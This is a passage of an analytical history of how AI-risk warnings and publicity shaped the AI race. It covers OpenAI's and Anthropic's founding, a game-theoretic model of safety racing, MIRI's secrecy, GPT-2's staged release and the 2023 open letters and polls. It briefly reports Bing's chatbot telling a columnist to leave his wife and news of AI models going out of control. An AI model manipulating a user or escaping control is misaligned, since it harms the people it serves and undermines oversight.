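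Elon Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and asked for more than $150 billion from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and that the suit was "sour grapes". On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, DW reports, because the missed deadline was a question of fact and substantial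 evidence supported the jury's finding. During the case, OpenAI also sent subpoenas to some of its critics. The case put the founders' emails on the public record but did not settle what their motives were.

### Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Safety concerns played a much clearer part here. Landau-Taylor writes that the founders cited ideas about AI alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, as their reason for leaving. Tallinn led the first funding round, supplying $25 million of the $124 million. Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced him that AI could end humanity, so his investment connects those published warnings to a frontier lab. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, soon added $500 million.

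Anthropic's founders were already building advanced AI at OpenAI and presumably would have continued there or elsewhere, so their departure mainly added a competitor rather than researchers. This mattered in late 2022, when, according to Mallaby's history, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Until then the companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

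### A model of the race

Before OpenAI existed, the safety field had already worked out why this would be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

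A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as the gap between the best possible team and the worst.

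Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth *s*, the chance that the winning AI works, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. It also loses 0.01 × ½, because the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier. The gain exceeds the loss whenever *s* is above ½, so both teams cut their safety until it reaches ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had kept to full safety, each would still have won half the time with no disaster, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25, but neither team can reach that outcome by raising its safety alone.

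The general solution depends on what the teams know. In the table, *x* is a team's own capability, Δ is the leader's margin over the second-best team, and safety is at most 1.

| What teams know | Safety | Chance of disaster at low µ | Chance of disaster at high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], if µ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / [(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] |
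| Everybody's | Δ/*e* (the leader's) | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / [*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] |

The last row is easiest to understand when *e* = 1. Suppose the leader has capability 0.8 and its rival 0.4. The rival can reach a score of 0.4 by dropping every precaution, so the leader risks losing if its safety level goes above 0.4, the size of its lead. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%.

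Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Less enmity always lowers the risk. The risk is also always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues call such knowledge an information hazard, in Bostrom's sense.

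Publicity can change three of the four quantities, but it can hardly change µ, which depends on the technology. It can attract new teams, as it helped to do with OpenAI, and reveal, or seem to reveal, how rivals are doing, as the rumour about Anthropic did. It could increase or reduce enmity. A shared fear of disaster might make rivals cooperate, but the same fear made Musk more hostile to DeepMind, whose progress was causing him "extreme mental stress" by February 2016.

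Risk rises most when the number of teams goes from one to two. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it chooses full safety and the risk is zero. By this reasoning, OpenAI's founding did great harm if Hassabis could have kept the best researchers in one project. Facebook's bid and the money behind its own AI laboratory make it doubtful that he could have.

The model also assumes that every team wants to avoid a disaster and already knows that skimping on safety can cause one, which is what the warnings were about. A team that had never heard of the danger would see no reason to keep its precautions, would set *s* to 0, and would be certain to cause a disaster if it won. The 50% risk of disaster with two well-informed rivals is terrible, but it is lower than that.

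Later models differ on how far fear restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because it would hurt every competitor equally whoever caused it. If so, a more frightening book would not affect that decision either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high the leader waits for safety research to catch up. How far fear restrains a firm depends largely on whether the firm can reduce the danger by holding back, as the leader can in this model.

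Their result on information is the opposite of the 2013 result. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a secret lead before its rival responds. In the older model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others. Real companies do respond to each other, so the newer model seems the better guide on this point, and its result counts against secrecy. The newer work mostly agrees with the old on the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

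### Would the race have come anyway?

Defenders of the people who gave the warnings most often argue that deep learning and cheap computing would have attracted the money anyway. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though his LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced. The amounts companies were paying are good evidence for this defence. In February 2016 Brockman wrote to Musk that Facebook paid one engineer $800,000 a year, that Google paid the researcher Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, and that Apple was offering people $550,000. Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012, partly because he found it too mainstream. Page, whose father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

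None of these people needed Bostrom to tell them that AI was valuable. But spending heavily on AI is different from racing to build AGI, and the big companies were slow to see what OpenAI saw. DeepMind's leaders looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force. Around 2019 they underestimated how much AI would improve from larger models alone, and the company fell behind for a while. Google had invented the transformer and had far more money than OpenAI, so something like ChatGPT would surely have appeared anyway, but probably later and with less of a rush.

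Another defence, which the documents give some support, is that the founders would otherwise have cared less about safety. Before selling to Google, DeepMind's founders obtained an agreement that an ethics board would control any future AGI. OpenAI's founders planned bylaws requiring their board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The likely alternatives to these founders were Page, if Musk's account of him is fair, and Zuckerberg, who called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016.

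Good intentions did not hold up well under competition, though. Musk signed a public letter in early 2023 asking for a pause in AI development and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI down so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. It is hard to imagine four industry leaders saying this if none of them had ever heard the warnings, but by then their own companies were the ones that would have to slow down.

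The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a different complaint. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that warnings of imminent AGI gave free publicity to companies that build language models, made them far more powerful than they deserved, and persuaded governments that the technology was vital. He thinks the warnings oversold AI. That premise looks weak by the end of 2026, but the point about publicity doesn't depend on it, because an accurate warning publicizes the companies just as well, perhaps better. Still, the claim fits 2015, when a few rich men had to take AGI on trust, better than it fits the period after ChatGPT, when hundreds of millions of people could try the product themselves.

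These are rough judgements of how much each event changed, and the ones about timing are the less certain:

| Event | Effect on dates | Effect on who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel funds DeepMind, 2010 | DeepMind starts perhaps a year or two sooner | Large: Google later buys a team with a head start |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Small | Modest: it strengthens the founders' interest in AGI |
| Puerto Rico and Musk's grants, 2015 | Close to none | Small |
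| OpenAI, 2015 | Largest: public chatbots arrive perhaps one to three years sooner | Large: Google gets a serious rival |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Months, through the hurried release of ChatGPT | Large: another frontier lab |

On this reading, Landau-Taylor is more right that the warnings affected who leads the race than that they caused it. People who took the warnings seriously founded or funded three of the leading companies, which would be a strange coincidence if the warnings had no effect. Google and Facebook are hard to reconcile with Torres's stronger claim that there would probably be no race without the warnings.

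Racing endangers everybody, but some of the people who gave the warnings ended up owning shares in the companies.

Staying quiet would have helped only if it had started very early. The events that most affected the timing depended on a mailing list, a conference for enthusiasts, a conversation in a factory canteen and an argument between friends. If Bostrom had not published his book in 2014, Musk would still have been frightened of AI and furious with Page. To keep the idea from Legg, Thiel and Tallinn, Yudkowsky would have had to stop writing in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone else was working on the problem.

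## Deliberate quiet from 2016 to 2022

By 2016 AI safety was no longer obscure. Bostrom had written a bestseller, Musk was warning his Twitter followers, and many AI researchers had heard the argument that AI could be dangerous, even if they didn't take it seriously. Much of the field still deliberately kept quiet through 2022. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, and many others talked to executives and officials rather than to voters. Keeping quiet could not restore the protection of obscurity, because the people most likely to act on the field's ideas already knew about them. It could still keep particular ideas from spreading, and perhaps avoid attracting more interest.

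### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to improve safety in a specific way. MIRI had long withheld ideas that looked useful for building AGI, but under the new policy it would by default also withhold results that did not look dangerous.

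MIRI's director, Nate Soares, described the aim of the research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It is hard to predict what a clearer concept will make possible, and he used two comparisons to explain why that mattered. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it would not help anyone build a more powerful machine. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares reasoned that MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might bring AGI closer if they resembled probability theory. Finding out which could take years,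 so he preferred to wait before publishing.

He also thought that the prospect of publishing made researchers shy away from ideas that might prove dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. He expected outsiders to miss little, since machine learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's theories and most people who read the papers misunderstood their purpose.

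MIRI expected the secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, get scientific criticism and raise money. It described these drawbacks as substantial, and they had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, when it was still obscure. Before the Puerto Rico conference of 2015, the institute had been shorter of money and had felt more need to win people over.

According to the policy announcement, none of the staff expected the private research to "die soon", and they thought secrecy would speed it up considerably. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not blame secrecy. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the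 theory sooner, but outsiders can't check this or learn much from the failure because MIRI kept the details private.

The feared shortage of money did not happen. By December 2020, MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy gave more than two-thirds of the total, so it may be mainly organisations whose largest donor already trusts them that can keep their work secret without losing funding.

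It is harder to say what the secrecy prevented. The private programme was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method neural networks use to learn through repeated small corrections. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI's ideas would matter less to AGI developers if existing deep learning was already close to the goal. That is roughly what happened, since the models that transformed the industry still learn by gradient descent. By MIRI's own reasoning, the danger it guarded against was probably small, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2018.

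Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought some safety researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts that the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, treats secrecy as a sign of poor results. A secretive group gets little outside feedback, and a group with impressive results would be tempted to show them off. The point about feedback is persuasive, but the one about temptation is weaker, because a group that fears its own discoveries will hide the best ones most carefully. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the report lacks the institute's defence.

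### GPT-2 and its headlines

OpenAI withheld research much more conspicuously. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that predicts the next word in a text and could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, not a loss of human control over AI. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It reasoned that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

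In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals so that people could study each one before the next came out. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
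| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Researchers did some useful work during the intervals between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a test by researchers at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. By November the Cornell team had credibility scores for three sizes of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the half-size model's 6.72, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model. Another team had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that OpenAI could not know about every threat. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be useful for it.

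Withholding the model did not keep the technology scarce for long. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

Several observers thought that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 drew more attention than the technology. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, an article from a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, makes this claim, as does The Gradient's *OpenAI*, a 2019 essay that urged the company to release the model. The essay's writer was not surprised that OpenAI had published impressive research, and thought the refusal to release all of it made the announcement special. This is a judgement by people who followed the news closely, as no one seems to have counted the articles or compared them with coverage of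 a similar model released in the ordinary way.

OpenAI had also courted the coverage. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?* describes how OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they all waited until the same day to publish. The briefing mixed news of GPT-2 with a general discussion of whether labs should release such models. Dozens of outlets then reported that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, although OpenAI said only that it was unsure the model was safe. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, a few journalists had access to the full model before OpenAI published its research, and one resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Some researchers complained that they had not seen the full model even though reporters had, and many suspected a publicity stunt.

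When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it told the world both that a powerful text generator existed and that it thought the model might be dangerous. This makes GPT-2 a better example of an attention hazard, and a poor test of whether keeping quiet attracts attention. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, replicated the model and said he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's policy, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

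That conversation could happen only because OpenAI had explained its reasons in public. Hugging Face also copied the staged release for its own models, as did a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a standard. A lab that wants others to follow its example of restraint has to tell them about it, and so gives up some of the benefit of secrecy.

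### Advising people in private

Much of the field's effort to influence the outside world took place in private conversations. One contributor to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* had expected AI alignment to go mainstream eventually and the quality of the debate to fall when it did. The contributor did not feel especially gifted at persuasive writing, and preferred to talk in detail with individuals and small groups and to advise people making important decisions. This was a major reason the contributor took a job at an industry lab. The contributor thought the plan had gone pretty well, "but you're not going to see much evidence of that publicly".

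This makes the strategy hard to judge. When an adviser talks a company out of a reckless decision, the public record doesn't show it, so private influence will look less successful than it was. But advisers may also overestimate their influence, and outsiders can't correct them.

Some people in the field still worked on outreach and policy. Robert Miles started a YouTube channel on AI safety in 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper began writing for Vox in 2018. Jason Matheny helped lead the task force behind a US government plan for AI in 2016 and founded CSET two years later. But another contributor to the same discussion recalled that the field's thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach.

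The quiet had other reasons besides the fear of starting a race. In the FAR AI interviews, Jamie Bernardi blamed rationalists' general mistrust of governments and a lack of faith that people could solve coordination problems. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, similarly wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that an international agreement to stop dangerous AI had looked so difficult that MIRI put more hope in a technical solution, even though no one had made much progress on one. MIRI had therefore aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work.

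Fear of a race was the strongest reason for leaving the public out, but it does not fit the events of these years very well. The leading labs were already competing when most voters had never heard of them. Safety researchers were talking privately with the people running those labs, and some worked for them. Keeping voters uninformed could not slow the labs down. At most, it delayed the entry of governments and other companies, which ChatGPT then drew in anyway.

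Daniel Filan, one of the experts FAR AI interviewed, compared the situation in AI to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were very worried about climate change. He called working inside the companies an "inside game" and pressuring them from outside an "outside game". The AI safety field had mostly played the inside game, while environmentalists had mostly played the outside game. Filan was not sure which works better, and thought there had to be some balance between them.

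The private strategy also left the field badly prepared. The contributor who had chosen to advise people privately expected support to grow gradually and the community to make bigger demands as it persuaded more people. The sudden change after ChatGPT came as a surprise, and in hindsight the contributor wished the community had had "huge asks" ready. Another participant rejected this complaint entirely, arguing that the response had gone well and that twenty years of groundwork explained why eminent scientists and mainstream newspapers took the danger seriously in 2023.

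### Grace and the case for slowing down

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace (2022) questioned the assumptions behind this approach in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She observed that people who fear a machine that could annihilate humanity often respond by trying to build a safe one first. She thought it was obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration that they could instead try to stop anyone from building the dangerous machine, at least until it was clearer how dangerous it was.

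She made fun of colleagues who thought they might be clever enough to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, but who considered it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people. They worked very hard on technical problems that looked extremely difficult, but took difficulty as a reason not to start on political ones.

Her argument undermines the policy of quiet, though secrecy is not its main subject. A few researchers can look for a technical solution in private, but slowing down an industry requires the agreement of governments, companies and probably voters, so someone has to tell them why they should agree. By choosing quiet, the field largely ruled out this option before seriously weighing its pros and cons. People usually defended quiet out of worry that publicity would fuel a race, and OpenAI's founders were the obvious example. But the founders were rich technologists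 who could start a lab, which most voters can't do.

### What the experts meant by insularity

When FAR AI's interviewer asked the 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety community had made, eight named insularity and nine named too much reliance on abstract theory. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose people partly for their differing opinions and partly because they were easy to reach, so the numbers do not measure opinion in the field as a whole. The interviewer also did not raise every theme with everyone, so the experts who did not name insularity did not necessarily disagree that it was a mistake.

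The eight had various faults in mind, most of which had little to do with secrecy. Some regretted the field's dismissive attitude to researchers who study present harms such as racial bias. Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for the social sciences or less jargon. Three experts said the field had historically undervalued public support and legislation, while four thought some people in the field were putting others off with views that were too extreme or strange. Insiders were unhappy with how the field dealt with outsiders, but they did not agree that it should simply seek more attention.

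Holly Elmore, who went on to lead the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, was the harshest critic of private influence. She condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals" that would put the right people in charge of the first AGI. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, worried that the field raised money, sought influence in companies and governments, gave jobs to believers and kept information secret. Each of these could be justified to some degree, but together they look like an attempt to gain power, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the stated motives are sincere.

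Deliberate quiet invites more suspicion than obscurity, because people can't suspect the motives of a group they have never heard of. Once they know that a group has money and advises the powerful, they wonder why it says so little in public, and they may well settle on an unflattering explanation. Researchers suspected OpenAI of marketing when it withheld GPT-2. A former Biden administration official told Politico that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as left-wing, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil".

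Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that isolation weakens the research itself. Safety researchers post much of their work on their own forums, which is quick but gives hostile experts little chance to find mistakes. The essay repeats a complaint from academics that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, keep reinventing existing methods. It also describes how, from about 2022, AI companies restricted what their staff could publish, for less idealistic reasons. A former OpenAI employee recalled reviewers who worried more about how a paper would look than whether it was right. Researchers who had joined the labs to have private influence could now find themselves barred from speaking publicly.

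### Lobbyists, populists and Leicht's reply

Transformer makes the most serious charge against the quiet years, that lobbyists, populists and radicalised individuals filled the vacuum they left. This is less convincing for the lobbyists, who would have come anyway because AI companies had a great deal of money to protect, though an established public campaign might have given legislators someone else to listen to. It is more convincing for the populists, who could define the issue as one of jobs, data centres and billionaires because few voters had heard any other account.

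The argument is weakest when applied to violence. The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's public chat group, so he had evidently heard the warnings. Transformer's fuller explanation is that the field raised the alarm before it had built a broad movement that could turn public fear into political action. That criticism is about the order of events, and staying quiet for longer would not have addressed it.

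Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a mass movement. He argues that a coalition trying to address everyone's worries about AI will end up dropping existential risk, the one concern it ought to keep. Popular causes such as a ban on new data centres can attract support without making good policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both.

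Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, calls this view "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. If safety advocates stay away, legislators will leave their concerns out.

In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Transformer concludes that the cause needs allies to get onto the agenda. But the poll also supports Leicht's fear, because allies with many more voters behind them would decide what to give up in a negotiation. McCoy's answer does not remove that danger, but argues that even a diluted cause may get something, which it could not do if it were absent.

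Leicht admits that he has no solution to the huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. His position is also a weaker defence of the quiet years than it seems, because legislators and voters can't give weight to experts' credibility unless the experts share their views. Even MIRI, which had gone furthest in keeping its work private, made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023.

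## The open letters of 2023 and the arrival of money and governments

In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a reporter asked the White House about human extinction, the heads of three leading labs warned of it in writing, and Britain's prime minister tried to reassure the public. The dates suggest that ChatGPT drew most of this attention, though the open letters of that spring often get the credit or the blame. The letters seem to have influenced what governments did with the attention.

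### Six months of news

News coverage of AI took off before the first open letter was published. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. According to Columbia Journalism Review, online coverage picked up around the time BuzzFeed announced plans to use ChatGPT for its content and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile history of what it calls the year of AI panic, quotes a Microsoft executive describing the columnist's article as one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

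OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, and newspapers reported it a week later. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose the pause if labs refused. It proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules while other AI research continued. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building AI itself. The list eventually reached 31,810 names, but no leading lab announced a pause.

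Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing. Some effective altruists were alarmed. One objected that a prominent member of their community was asking governments to commit to military strikes, including against nuclear powers. Yudkowsky replied to such critics that he meant states enforcing a treaty, and that he opposed violence by individuals.

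In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories.

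Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter. The later statement was much easier for them to accept because it contained no specific demands on their companies.

### What the letters changed

Few polls were timed to separate the effect of the letters on public opinion from that of ChatGPT. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) is the most useful because its interviews took place from 26 to 30 January, after ChatGPT's release and before the letters. In it, 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race, up from 44% in 2015. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so news about ChatGPT may not explain much of even this increase.

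The other surveys span a longer period or begin too late. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, a period that contains almost everything described above. YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 Americans on 3 April how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, but there is no earlier result to compare with theirs. In Britain, YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI was the only cause that more people chose than in the previous year, though far more people chose nuclear war.

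The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* uses a stricter test, counting how many of about 300 Americans mention AI when asked to name three possible causes of extinction, with no answers suggested.

| Question | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT, before the letters | After the pause letter | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (summer 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
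| Worried that AI could threaten humanity (Monmouth University Poll) | 44% (2015) | 55% (January 2023) | – | – |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, US) | – | – | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (June 2025) |
| Choose AI as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov, UK) | 7% (February 2022) | – | 17% (2023) | – |
| Name AI unprompted (Existential Risk Observatory) | – | 7% (December 2022) | 12% (April 2023) | 34% (2026) |

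The Observatory's first two results are less informative than they look. With samples of 300, a measured rise of five points is consistent with a true rise anywhere from almost zero to nearly ten points.

Later polls may be better evidence. General unease in the Pew surveys never fell below 50% again. But YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about extinction had dropped to 43% in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* put it at 36% a year later, and YouGov (2025) reported a recovery from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. Perhaps chatbots caused a lasting unease, while the letters added a fear of extinction that faded when they left the news, but the questions and samples differ too much for this to be more than a guess.

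The letters had a clearer effect on the language of the news. Ryazanov and colleagues counted a monthly average of 132 articles before ChatGPT's launch and 842 after it, a little over six times as many, although their summary gives the increase as tenfold. The share of language about warnings roughly tripled. In a sample of sentences about danger classified by two readers, the proportion that mentioned broad or unspecified threats from AI about doubled, to around 30%. The study period ends on 31 May, so it includes the pause letter and the first day of reports on the extinction statement. But stories about fraud, cheating and other specific abuses made up a large part of the rise, and the products prompted those stories. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) likewise found that articles about short-term risks increased most in the Swedish press, and articles about long-term risks only modestly.

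Newspapers had also covered existential risk before 2023. A blog post from the University of Nottingham (2023) counted more than 2,000 English-language articles on AI and existential risk since 2005, with the number rising markedly from about 2017.

Most people who expressed fear of AI did not feel much urgency about it. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reported a May 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, and the Center for AI Safety cited it as evidence of growing public concern. But three or four days after the extinction statement, Elsey and Moss surveyed Americans for the research group Rethink Priorities and estimated that most did not actively worry about AI. The gap persisted in 2026, when Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported that 27% of American voters thought extinction from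 AI likely, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

The letters probably mattered more to politicians than to voters. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the extinction statement within days. He wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", and soon announced an international summit on AI safety. He could talk about extinction without sounding foolish because the people building AI had just done so, whereas ChatGPT alone would have given him reasons to discuss jobs, cheating and British industry.

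### MIRI asks the world to stop

MIRI changed course that year because it had become less hopeful about research and slightly more hopeful about politics. Malo Bourgon wrote that events such as ChatGPT's release had made many groups, including policymakers, more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI no longer expected researchers to make AI safe in time, so it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards machines smarter than people.

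In 2018 MIRI was keeping its results secret by default, but by late 2023 it had "shifted focus in the direction of broad public communication" (MIRI, 2023), including a TED talk, podcasts and the TIME article. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Readers of Bourgon's update mostly approved, but one predicted that MIRI would win little political influence and discourage people from technical research. Another asked why an institute that had to convince the public was still publishing its views on LessWrong. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which had tested several media items on readers, reported that Yudkowsky's TIME article had been fairly effective. Others found its tone unprofessional. At the end of 2024, MIRI had enough money for about two years and was unsure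 where more would come from (MIRI, 2024).

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. That autumn the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The institute's website shows 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter received.

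The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025. The campaign may have contributed, but AI also improved greatly over those twenty months. The Observatory attributes the next increase, to 34% in 2026, to faster progress and a summer of news about AI models that had gone out of control. The effect of MIRI's new policy is therefore hard to isolate, as is the effect of the 2023 letters, because the campaign and the technology became more prominent at the same time.

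### How much money arrived

The safety field grew quickly by its own standards. Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that it had roughly 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The table mixes grants, promises and purchases, so its columns show the scale of the sums but cannot be added up.

| Years | Money for AI safety | People | Money for building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
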